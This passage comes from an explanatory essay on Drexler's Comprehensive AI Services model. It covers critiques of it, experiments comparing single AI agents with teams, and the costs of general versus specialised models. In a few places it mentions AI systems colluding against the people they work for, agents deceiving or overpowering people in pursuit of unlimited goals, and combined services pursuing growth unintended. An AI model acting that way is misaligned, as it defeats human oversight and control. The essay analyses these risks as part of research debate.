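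Drexler also cites a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks had the same design, but during training they specialised in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This is good evidence that a division of labour can arise without anyone planning it. However, the networks were parts of one model trained on one kind of task, so the experiment did not test whether services from different developers could work together.

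Drexler is more confident in the map as a way of thinking about services than in vectors as a way of building the matching system. Developers could instead use a fixed list of services, or have a language model read the descriptions and choose one. The follow-up describes the map as a rather "flat" organisation, in which the system searches for a service afresh for each task. Drexler thinks AI development since then looks more like a set of stable roles, with some systems regularly delegating work to others.

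### Following an unfamiliar task

A request that no existing service covers would go to a system that can adapt a service or train a new one. If that failed, the request would go to AI research services, which are slower and more expensive but cover a wider range of tasks. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A company generates electricity with underwater turbines, whose blades are made of a new composite material. It wants a weekly list of the blades that need repair. Nobody has inspected blades like these before.

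**Existing services.** The company submits its request with photographs from an underwater drone. The matching system finds the closest service, which inspects wind turbines. Within a minute, this service returns a list of blades with suspected cracks, but it has mistaken some barnacles for cracks and missed some real damage.

The company might never find this out, because the list looks the same whether or not the service is any good at the task. In Drexler's picture, a request that falls into a gap passes to a broader service, but in practice something has to detect the gap. Suppose the company takes some blades out of the water and finds 20 damaged ones, but the service had listed only 11 of them. The company needs it to find at least 19, so the wind turbine service can't do the job.

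**Adaptation.** A system that specialises in adapting services now receives the wind turbine inspector, 3,000 underwater photographs labelled by engineers, and a day of computing time. It returns a version that can tell barnacles from cracks. The new version finds 16 of another 20 damaged blades.

Adaptation could have failed because there were too few photographs, or because the engineers did not know which cracks mattered. An adapted service might also pass its test in winter and fail in summer, when different seaweed grows on the blades. In this case, the four blades it missed look undamaged from the outside. Layers of the composite have separated beneath the surface, so more training on photographs would not help.

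**AI research.** The research services receive the original request, the results of both attempts and a much larger budget. One service works out that the damage must be internal and suggests using recordings of the turbines' vibrations. Others design and train several systems that combine vibrations with photographs, and another compares them. After four months, they deliver a service that finds 19 out of 20 damaged blades. They may also have produced a general method for combining the two kinds of data. If so, the next similar request might take only a day of adaptation.

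The research could fail because the vibrations don't reveal the damage either, or because blades break too rarely to provide enough examples. It could also achieve the wrong goal. A system that listed every blade for repair would find all 20 damaged ones, but the company would waste a lot of money replacing sound blades. Answering some questions might require cutting blades open, which would take people or capable robots.

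| Service | Time to first result | Cost of first result | Damaged blades found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wind turbine inspector | 1 minute | $5 | 11 |
| Adapted inspector | 1 day | $3,000 | 16 |
| New inspector from AI research | 4 months | $500,000 | 19 |

The company would pay most of the cost only once. Over 10,000 inspections, the research would cost $50 per inspection, which could be a bargain. If the company owned a single turbine and planned to scrap it next year, it would do better to hire a diver, even though the research services would make the task feasible to automate.

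Slow research on some new tasks would only slightly reduce the share of tasks machines can do. Suppose, as before, that the list of human tasks grows by 5% a year. If nine out of ten new tasks take a day of adaptation and the tenth takes four months of research, the average delay is about 13 days, and machines can do about 99.8% of all tasks at any moment.

Failures are more serious than delays because they accumulate. If research never succeeded for one in a hundred of the 629 tasks that the earlier list of 1,000 gained in ten years, machines would still be unable to do about six of them. That would hardly matter to most customers, but it would prevent full automation if the definition requires machines to be able to do every task. Drexler claims only that services would become *asymptotically* comprehensive, so his model could come arbitrarily close to meeting that definition without ever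 meeting it.

### Agents as optional products

The turbine company might want a robot that swims down, examines the blades and decides which to repair first. This robot would be an agent, and Drexler does not object to it. The collection of services would build agents as products for customers who needed them. But he denies that the collection needs a general agent to develop new abilities.

In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) contrasts the two ways of imagining advanced AI. The table paraphrases part of the comparison.

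| | General agents | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Separate agents | A network of services |
| How to evaluate an action | By one overall measure of how good the world is | By how well it serves the task |
| How AI improves | An agent improves itself | Services automate AI research |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | Better performance and a narrower focus |

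Drexler argues that AI can meet people's needs without general agents. People want AI to do jobs such as driving cars, caring for patients or proving theorems, and no single job requires every ability. They will also want new things, so there must be a general way to add abilities, but development services can provide it. He concludes that a self-modifying general agent would be harder to build and more dangerous, and would offer customers nothing extra.

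The last step depends on services being able to work together about as well as the parts of a single agent. Critics doubt this, especially for long jobs in which each decision depends on many earlier ones. Drexler replies in the report that coordinating other services, and giving the user a single seamless interface to them, would itself be a service. This reasonably describes what the collection would need, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the coordinating service without making it a general agent.

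Drexler also argued that putting so many different abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated. In the follow-up, he concedes that language models weaken this argument significantly, though not decisively, because they show how one system can have very broad abilities. He also writes that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.

Even in 2019, Drexler thought that people would probably create general agents, although they were optional, unless someone actively prevented it. He thought this partly because so many people want to fulfil an old dream, and he expected advanced services to make it easier. He also warned that services might behave like an agent in combination without anyone intending it. For example, one service might propose projects, another might allocate computing to whichever projects bring in the most money, and a third might copy the most successful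 proposers. Together, the three might pursue growth quite persistently even if each did only its assigned task.

### General intelligence without one general agent

Drexler's model does without a single unified agent, but it still needs generality, so it doesn't imply that narrow AI could do all human work. Drexler writes in the report that "broad, extensible, integrated CAIS in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", and the slides likewise equate automated service development with general intelligence.

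All three adjectives in that sentence are requirements. Nilsson's 1,500 programs, one for each job, would be broad, but they would be extensible only if something could write a new program when a new job appeared. They would not be integrated if a homeowner with flickering lights had to work out which program to call. MIRI's Kludge AI fails in much the same way.

Drexler's collection of services comes closer to MIRI's standard because it can transfer what it has learned. When the adaptation service started from a wind turbine inspector, knowledge about one kind of blade helped with a different kind. But the knowledge moved between two systems rather than within one mind, so someone who thinks general intelligence requires a single learner could still refuse to call the collection generally intelligent.

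Whether full automation requires AGI depends on what AGI means. If it means a collection of systems that can do or learn any human task, comprehensive services would be AGI, and Drexler agrees that full automation requires it. If it means one trained model that can do everything, his account doesn't require it but doesn't rule it out, since one service could in principle cover every task. If it means a general agent with goals of its own, Drexler holds that machines could do all human work without one.

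Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has summarised and discussed Drexler's report, makes a similar point. Taken together, the services can do any task, like AGI, but they lack other properties that people often associate with AGI, such as searching through long-term plans for a way to achieve an unlimited goal, even if the plan involves deceiving or overpowering people. Shah does not much mind which system is called "AGI", as long as people are clear about which of these properties it has.

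Drexler's position is partly true by definition, as is the shortest argument that full automation is AGI. "Comprehensive" services include every service, so it makes no sense to object that a general agent could provide one more. Drexler makes this point himself, and adds that a critic can still reject the model as unfeasible or incoherent. The disagreement is therefore about whether a comprehensive collection of services could exist without including a general agent.

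The service most likely to need general intelligence is the one that develops other services. In Shah's example, it could not edit genomes itself, but could create another service that learned how to. To do that, it would have to understand what a biologist wanted, find suitable data and recognise whether the new service had damaged the wrong gene. It would have to do the same kind of work for underwater turbines, tax law and counselling. Several development services could divide these fields among themselves, but something would still have to handle requests that involved more than one service's fields.

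Drexler could accept a development service that knew almost everything, because his ideal translator does too, as long as the service built what the client ordered and then stopped. This seems realistic when the client orders a system that inspects turbines and finds 19 of every 20 damaged blades. It is harder to imagine when the client wants a company run well for the next ten years, because the service would first have to decide what "well" meant and might have to revise its answer many times.

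## Whether separate services can be combined to do whole jobs

The AI researcher Richard Ngo's main objection to Drexler's model, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), is that it faces a dilemma. It is harder to make sure that more powerful services are safe, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

Ngo agreed with much of the model. He expected services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For instance, software might learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding law as lawyers do. But he thought the services might never become comprehensive. They could spread through every industry and still be unable to do the hardest intellectual work, such as fundamental research, by the time separately developed general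 agents overtook them.

The second half of the dilemma matters most for full automation, because services that cannot be combined well will leave some jobs undone. The first half also matters, because a service powerful enough to do a whole difficult job alone might be the general agent that Drexler wanted to do without.

### The chief executive

Ngo and Rohin Shah argued about the dilemma using the job of a chief executive as an example. The goal is open-ended, since a company could always do more to succeed, and decisions can take years to show results. A chief executive also has to deal with events nobody planned for, such as a hurricane hitting a factory or, in Ngo's example, a need to hire mercenaries to defend a supply chain. Nearly all the work is thinking and talking, so Ngo considered advising a chief executive about as hard as being one.

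Suppose a hurricane floods the only factory of a company that makes hospital beds. One service estimates that repairs will cost $40 million, another negotiates with the insurer, a third looks for a manufacturer that could make the beds in the meantime, and a fourth forecasts demand. These are all bounded jobs, and each service might do its own perfectly.

But the answers affect one another. The insurer will pay $35 million only if the company rebuilds on the same site. Hospitals are switching to a lighter bed, which the old factory could not make. The other manufacturer wants a three-year contract, which makes little sense if the factory will reopen in one year. Something has to notice these connections, and none of the four tasks includes that.

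The company could add a coordinating service, but Ngo thought that combining services for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. A coordinator might also have to follow a plan for years, which would make it hard to keep bounded. The company could instead give one powerful system all the information and tell it to maximise shareholder value. That system could see the connections, but it would be an agent with an open-ended goal. Ngo expected companies to move in this direction. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategy, or on the way another AI carried it out, the company would have no reason to keep one.

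Ngo gave his own critique of Drexler as another example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep in mind and keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He could not see how a service that understood the ideas would work with a separate one that wrote the essay. He accepted that a general intelligence could have parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or at least be able to understand, each part's job, because developers were already getting better results by training whole systems and letting the parts develop. Without that requirement, he pointed out, one could call each lobe of the brain a service.

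### An AI adviser and a human who approves

Shah thought people would probably stay in charge of important decisions for a long time, with AI advisers doing most of the work. He compared this to using Google Maps, where he nearly always follows the directions but checks that they don't lead down a closed road. Checking takes little time, so a company with a human chief executive need not be much slower than one without.

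He also suggested that a coordinator could consist of bounded services. One service might think about a long-term task for an hour, write a plan and stop. Another would read the plan, carry out the next step and stop. The company that makes hospital beds could run these two in turn for ten years, with neither working for more than an hour at a time. Shah acknowledged that the long-term aim would then be in the plan, but he thought this was still an improvement, partly because people can read a plan. The company might still be run badly, because each new hour of planning could draw only on what earlier services had written down.

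Ngo replied that a human who merely approves an AI's decisions is like someone holding a finger over a stop button. The AI would do the job of today's chief executives, and the human would resemble a board of directors. Shah answered that people have considerable control over chief executives. That is true, but it is more relevant to safety than to who is doing the work.

Whether a job with a human approver is fully automated depends on what the approver contributes. Suppose the approver reads 100 plans a year and rejects four.

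- If the four plans would have lost money, the approver is catching mistakes. The machines are not "unaided", so they do not meet the definition of HLMI.
- If the owners want to keep the factory in the founder's home town whatever it costs, the approver is telling the machines what the owners want. This is closer to being a customer, like the homeowner who rejects a kitchen layout.
- If the four plans were better than the ones that replaced them, the machines would do the job better alone. Full automation of the job is feasible, but it has not happened.

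These cases may be hard to tell apart, because nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have gone. If an approver spends two hours a week on a job that would take a chief executive sixty, the job is about 97% automated when measured by hours, but not automated at all under the strictest definition based on use.

### When a service becomes an agent

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that "service" is too vague a word to separate Drexler's model from AGI. It covers everything from simple image classifiers to systems that plan strategy or do AI research, and the more advanced services are hard to distinguish from AGI. Dai also asked why somebody couldn't create an AGI by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and giving both access to the internet. Shah thought Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system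 towards one long-term goal and its aim would depend on what people asked it to plan.

Dai's objection is serious, because an AI chief executive with a ten-year contract would count as a service, as would a system that ran a two-year research programme. Drexler's claim is more interesting if no single service does a whole job of this kind.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues that even systems built as tools face pressure to become agents. A tool that recommends a trade has to wait for a person to make it, while an agent can make the trade immediately. An agent can also decide what to look up, which calculations to run and what to learn next, so it may become more intelligent as well as faster. Shah replied that separate services could improve one another's thinking, so a collection of them would get much of this benefit without a general agent. But he agreed that removing the boundaries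 between services would bring large gains.

The pressure seems real. OpenAI's researchers now give agents tasks that would take a person several hours, and the agents choose their own steps. But these agents still work on assigned tasks and stop when they finish, so Branwen's argument has so far been more accurate about how AI works within a task than about whether it has long-term goals.

### Drexler's plan for large projects

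*Framework for a Hypercapable World* (Drexler, 2026) describes how a collection of AI systems could take on very large projects. Several systems propose competing plans and criticise one another's. Other AI systems advise people on the plans' problems and trade-offs, and people choose one. Specialised systems then carry out bounded parts of it, each with its own budget and authority. Others review the results, and the plans change accordingly. Human institutions already work like this, and Drexler notes that they have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody involved understood everything.

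After the hurricane, one planner might propose rebuilding the factory and another might propose closing it permanently. A critic of the first plan would have a reason to ask whether hospitals still wanted the old bed. This makes it more likely that one of the services would notice the connections between the four reports, even though no single service had that job.

The systems might also cooperate against the people they work for. Drexler answers that collusion requires a shared improper goal, while the planners, critics and monitors in his proposal have opposing roles and different training. If a company used copies of one model for every role, as many do now, the critic could easily miss the same problems as the planner.

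The comparison with human institutions is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone who worked on the Moon landings had general intelligence, so an engineer could notice a problem outside their own job and tell a colleague. The project shows that no one has to understand everything, but it doesn't show that each part can be done by something that understands only that part. Drexler also leaves the choice of plan to people, as he did in his 2019 report, so machines would not do all the work.

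Shah thinks that, with enough data and computing power, one integrated system will do better than a structured collection of services at any particular task. Harder tasks need more of both, so he expects collections to do the most complex work at any given time until integrated systems catch up. Drexler told him that subjects such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links, so separate services would lose little by not sharing everything. That is plausible for those subjects but much less so for one company's insurance, demand and manufacturing. Shah and Ngo agreed that the crux was how well complex tasks can be divided.

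### One agent against several

Researchers can test whether combining services works by giving the same tasks to one AI agent and to a team of agents. The comparison is fair only if both have about the same computing power, because ten agents with ten times as much might do better for that reason alone. In most of these experiments, the team members are copies of one general model with different instructions. The results therefore show how dividing the work affects performance, but provide little evidence about services trained for different jobs.

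*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four designs of team. The agents worked independently in the first, debated as equals in the second, followed a manager in the third, and had both a manager and some direct discussion in the fourth. The study tested 260 combinations of model, design and type of task, and gave each system the same total number of tokens for reasoning.

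| Type of task | Change in success rate from using a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Running commands on a computer | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and teams with a manager 63.1%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the manager then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. It also used much of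 its budget on messages.

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They rarely helped on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The software and command-line results are rough because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, but the difference between finance and Minecraft is too large to be due to chance.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, give a mathematical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write from C. Then

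I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. If the service that dealt with the insurer left out the condition about rebuilding on the same site, even a brilliant coordinator could not recover it from the report.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, and gave single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, single agents were right 41.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.8% for the best team design. With 10,000 tokens, the gap almost disappeared, with single agents at 42.6% and the best team design at 42.3%.

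The inequality assumes that the single agent uses everything it sees perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the material with random ones, a team that worked through it in steps did better than a single agent. The inequality also assumes that the messages come only from information the single agent already has, but a robot that inspects the flooded factory can report something new. And no chief executive of a large company reads every document, so without summaries, they would often not have the information at all.

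Dividing a job into roles doesn't always require several agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) tested a single agent that played each role in a team in turn. It did about as well as teams built on the same model, and cost less to run because it could reuse its processing of what it had already read. If five roles need the same 10,000-token file, five separate agents process 50,000 tokens between them, while one agent processes the file once. This reuse doesn't work for teams that combine different models, which are closer to what Drexler first had in mind.

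### Many small teams

Teams did better in longer experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), reported in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. The experiments used 12 tasks, such as writing fast code for graphics chips and formalising mathematical proofs, and each agent worked for 12 hours. A group of 100 agents could work separately, as one big team, or as ten teams of ten. When the agents worked separately or in ten teams, only the best result was kept. Team members shared notes on a forum and had no manager.

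Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried such a large team. The advantage over separate agents follows roughly from a formula for the expected best of N attempts:

best score ≈ average score + aₙ × standard deviation

Here aₙ grows slowly with the number of attempts, from about 1.54 for 10 to 2.51 for 100. On a task about classifying the points of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. This gives

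100 separate agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7

10 teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1

so the teams should win by about 13%. They actually won by 17%.

A company can't use this method to replace its chief executive, because it can't run itself a hundred times and keep the best result. Each of the 12 tasks also had an automatic scorer, while the results of a decision about rebuilding a factory may not be clear for years. The network task offers a more relevant comparison, which doesn't depend on picking the best run. Doubling a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by only 0.7 points. Using the same extra computing for a second agent, so that two worked together for 6 hours, raised it by 5.4 points. The second agent could try a different approach while the first was stuck, as human colleagues do.

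Wang and colleagues also found that teams did worse when one agent acted as manager and assigned the work. This is some evidence against the idea that the way to automate a complex job is to put a coordinator in charge of many specialists. It doesn't necessarily contradict the good results of managed teams in finance, where teams without a manager did almost as well.

### Why handovers fail

Other experiments did not match costs, but they help explain what goes wrong when agents pass work to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked pairs of coding agents to add two features to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected the same parts of the code. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features.

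The agents could message each other at any time, which reduced direct clashes between their edits but did not make them succeed more often. Some messages were vague or arrived too late to affect a decision, and agents sometimes ignored direct questions. They also broke promises about what they would change, or overwrote a partner's work because they wrongly expected the two versions to fit together. Occasionally they negotiated a sensible division of the work. Much stronger models have come out since, and these look like failures that better models could learn to avoid.

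Teams can also lose a right answer that one member has already found. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared a team's first and final answers on 371 school mathematics problems. Discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into right ones. Across ten benchmarks, five of the six team designs did worse overall than a single agent, and one of those five used more than four times as many tokens. But on a separate set of research tasks, a team with a planner and several specialists succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 37.6% for a single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. They ran that test only once, with GPT-4.1, now an old model.

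*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of a large job a lead agent should hand over. The agents had to recreate a program without seeing its code, by running it and reading its documentation. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. In the most efficient setup, helpers explored the program and made plans, then the lead wrote and checked the code alone. This worked as well as delegating every stage and cost half as much.

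The helpers that explored could also be much cheaper models. A strong lead with cheap explorers achieved nearly half the improvement that a team of strong agents did, for about 14% of the extra cost. When the lead had cheap helpers write the code instead, the result was worse than when it worked alone. Adding more than four programmers brought little benefit, because they split the program into more files for the lead to fit together. Leads that kept working at the same time as their helpers sometimes finished the whole task before the helpers reported back.

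But where to divide the work depends on the job. On another test, the agents received an outline of the program, so much of the planning was already done, and delegating the writing helped most.

These results give some support to both Ngo and Drexler. After the hurricane, separate services could investigate the insurance, the market and possible manufacturers at the same time, and several planners could propose what to do. The evidence from finance and exploring programs suggests that this would work well. But every part of the final plan depends on the others, which makes it more like the code that the lead agent wrote best when working alone. At present, the most efficient AI chief executive would probably be one strong agent with many helpers, and that agent would need the broad understanding that Ngo described.

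A more divided system might still be able to do the job. A team that needs five times the computing power may still be cheaper than a human chief executive, and Drexler's claim about feasibility requires only that the services succeed. The experiments were also far shorter than the job. The longest took 12 hours and had a fixed goal, whereas a chief executive may have to change the company's goals several times in ten years.

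The balance also seems to shift as models improve. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a stronger model, teams helped less on tasks that were easy for the model but still helped a lot on hard ones. Kim and colleagues similarly found little benefit where single agents already did well. This fits Shah's expectation that collections will do the hardest work at any given time and that single systems will later take it over. If Shah is right, full automation might first become feasible through a collection and later require fewer and fewer separate systems.

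### General ability from a group of limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for the possibility that general intelligence could appear in a group of AI agents before it appears in any single one. In this scenario, which they call "patchwork AGI", agents with different skills and tools delegate tasks to one another until the group can do what people can do, although no member can. They cite Drexler's model as a precedent, but they worry more about general ability arising without anybody designing it.

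Their example is a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator combines the results. No agent can produce the report alone, mainly because each has different tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could at least attempt it. The finance experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence for the patchwork idea, since its single agents had the same tools as the teams and still succeeded much less often.

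Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could appear gradually, as agents gain skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. There might be no clear moment when it arrives, because tests of individual models would not detect it. They suggest monitoring whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of fields. The same approach could help measure full automation, because a benchmark that tests one model at a time can underestimate what machines can do together, as it would have in finance.

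A patchwork AGI could also have aims of its own. Tomašev and colleagues compare it to a corporation, which can pursue goals that none of its employees has. Drexler similarly warned that services might behave like an agent when combined. If so, a company that divided its chief executive's job among bounded services might still be a general agent as a whole.

The group might even include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the group set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical work. This reverses Shah's arrangement, in which AI does most of the work and a person approves it. Neither arrangement would be full automation in practice. If a company run by AI hires an electrician to reconnect a flooded factory, the electrician is still doing a job, even if AI has replaced all the managers.

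## The cost of one general model and of many specialised ones

Even if separate services could together do every job, developing them one at a time might cost too much. The researcher Matthew Barnett raised this problem in June 2023. He still agreed with much of Drexler's 2019 report, but thought it had neglected foundation models, which can be trained once and used for many tasks. After reading the report, he had imagined that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. That made some sense when training budgets were tiny, but it would be extremely wasteful if each model needed 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training to perform adequately.

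Barnett acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this, and Drexler's report does include services that adapt existing systems. But Drexler did not foresee in the report that one expensive round of training could be the starting point for almost every service in the economy.

### Sharing the cost of training

Suppose people want to automate N tasks, and a separate system for each one costs c to train. The total is N × c. A general model costs F to train and then a to adapt to each task, so its total is F + N × a. The two totals are equal when

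N = F / (c − a)

and the general model is cheaper for any larger number of tasks, as long as a is less than c.

In Barnett's invented example, a separate system costs $1 trillion per task, the general model costs $999 billion, and each adaptation costs $1 billion. The two approaches break even at a single task, and every further task costs a thousandth as much with the general model. These figures strongly favour the general model. If each adaptation cost $900 billion instead, the break-even point would move to about ten tasks, and the general model would save only 10% on each task after that.

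| Number of tasks | Separate systems | General model, $1 billion per adaptation | General model, $900 billion per adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.01 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $91 trillion |

So the argument depends much more on cheap adaptation than on the price of the general model. Adapting a model to many office tasks is now very cheap, because a user can describe the task in a few sentences. But AI companies still spend a lot on teaching models particular skills. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a supply chain of firms was building practice environments to teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel thought this would be pointless if AI models were about to learn on the job as people do.

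An Excel environment teaches a skill to one model that millions of customers then use, so the environment's cost looks like part of F. But if every new skill needs another environment, F grows with the number of tasks and the general model loses some of its advantage.

Adaptation costs also differ between tasks. A model that could already translate would probably not be equally cheap to adapt to all of Barnett's example tasks, which include translation, stacking boxes and driving. If F is the cost of building the general model and aₖ is the cost of adapting it to task k, the total is F + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N. The general model is good value if the average adaptation cost is low, but full automation isn't reached until even the most expensive adaptation is done. Adapting the model to draft contracts might take an afternoon, while adapting it to rewire old houses might take years of collecting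 data from robots.

### The cost of running a model

Apart from the cost of training, a general model usually costs more to run than a specialised one, because it has abilities that the task doesn't need. Barnett therefore expected developers to adapt a general model to a task and then compress it as far as they could. He thought a chief executive's job would probably benefit from an extremely general model, but that acceptable translation would need far less computing power.

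Suppose a general model already exists and costs g per use. A small specialised model would cost s per use, plus k to develop. The specialised model saves money if the number of uses is greater than

k / (g − s)

Suppose an insurer can have a general model read claim forms for 1 cent each, or spend $50,000 developing a small model that reads them for 0.1 cents each. The insurer would recover the development cost after about 5.6 million forms, which takes a little over three months at 20 million forms a year. If the general model's price fell to half a cent, it would take 12.5 million forms to recover the cost. A museum with only 10,000 old letters to read would spend less using the general model than developing its own.

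Specialised models make the most sense for common, repetitive tasks. People also do a huge number of rare tasks, and a collection of models that covered every task would probably need general models for many of the rare ones, if only because nobody would pay to develop specialised models for them.

Small models can make repetitive work much cheaper. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor for running language models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40–70% of the requests that three agent systems were sending to large ones. If all requests to the large models cost the same, the switch would cut the total bill by 36–68%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the requests a small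 model can handle are likely to be shorter. A chip maker also has an interest in efficient models.

A general model can also be cheap. In the medical tests in *From Small to Large* (2026), a thousand correct answers cost $3.29 from GPT-5.6 Luna but only $0.32 from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller general model that was one percentage point less accurate. Accuracy rose by 22 points as the price of a thousand questions went from 5 to 27 cents, but by only 1.5 points over the next sevenfold increase in price. Most of the smaller models remained well short of human experts, so they were not good enough to work alone.

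### Hanson's case for many small advances

The economist Robin Hanson had argued for years that AI would improve through many small advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared intelligence to living organisms and the industrial economy, which improve through "lots of little things". Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, reports that Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. That now looks much too late, at least for intellectual work, but he could still be right about the size of the advances.

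Hanson also suggested a test using citations. If AI depended unusually heavily on a few breakthroughs, a few papers should receive a larger share of citations in machine learning than in other fields. He expected no great difference.

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler's report, separates this issue from the question of how many tasks one system has to do. Critics such as Ngo and Shah expected splitting some large sets of tasks between services to be very inefficient. Hanson compared them to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to produce a few gigantic firms. Firms tend to do work themselves when it has to fit closely with their other decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise they often buy it from someone else, and most industries have more than one firm. Hanson thought people were making a similar mistake when they expected very capable AI to have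 little internal structure.

The comparison with firms supports Drexler where a service's output is easy to specify, as with reading a claim form. It supports him less on running a company, where the work has to fit closely with everything else. Foundation models add a reason for concentration that has little to do with coordination. Barnett expected only a few firms to supply the best models because training them costs so much, even if thousands of other firms adapted them.

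Small advances can also have a sudden combined effect. Physicists made many improvements before the first nuclear test. None produced an explosion by itself, but the finished bomb released the energy of about 22,000 tons of TNT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to hundreds of small changes. Hanson expected progress to happen this way, but all the changes went into one model, which became better at a great many tasks at once, as Barnett would expect.

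Hanson and Barnett therefore disagree more about how many tasks each discovery affects than about how large discoveries are. Shah's explanation is that a discovery can affect many tasks because nearly all tasks need the same few underlying abilities at close to human level. AI would be worse than people at almost everything until it acquired those abilities, and would then overtake people at many tasks within a short time.

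### How suddenly full automation could arrive

With Barnett's figures and a budget of $1 trillion a year, developers who built separate systems would automate one task a year for a century. Developers who built a general model would automate one task in the first year and the other 99 in the following five weeks. If adapting the general model to each task cost $900 billion, they would need 91 years to automate all 100.

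Because models become more general gradually, Barnett did not expect a jump quite like this. He guessed that the most general models would need between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ times as much training computation as models barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks. If training computation quadrupled every year, that increase would take roughly 8 to 17 years. Better algorithms could shorten the time, especially if AI helped to find them.

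If Hanson is right about both discoveries and tasks, the share of work that machines can do should rise slowly and unevenly, affecting different occupations in different decades. People would have more warning, but they might wait a very long time for machines that can do the last tasks.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested how AI progress spreads across tasks. They took more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that involve text, gave examples of them to 41 language models, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the results. A result succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without changes. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten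 times as long.

Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Success rates varied only moderately between fields, from 49.8% in law to 69.0% for the written part of installation, maintenance and repair. One would expect this breadth if many tasks benefit from the same general model, but the improvement was steady, which is closer to Hanson's view. The breadth comes partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time a worker needs by at least 10%, so tasks on which AI was making no progress, including purely physical ones, were unlikely to be included.

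If the trend continued, the best models would succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because progress might slow down. But METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice the historical rate, so progress might instead be faster than the scenario assumes.

Steady progress on tasks could still automate whole jobs rather suddenly. Suppose a job has 20 tasks and a machine has the same independent chance p of succeeding at each. Its chance of doing all 20 is p²⁰, which is about 0.1% when p is 70%, 12% when p is 90%, and 54% when p is 97%. Real tasks are not independent, and a machine that fails once can often try again, but the example shows how workers could see little threat to their jobs until quite late. Even if machines became able to do the work this quickly, firms would take longer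 to use them, especially for work that needs robots.

### Drexler's update and the objection about unity

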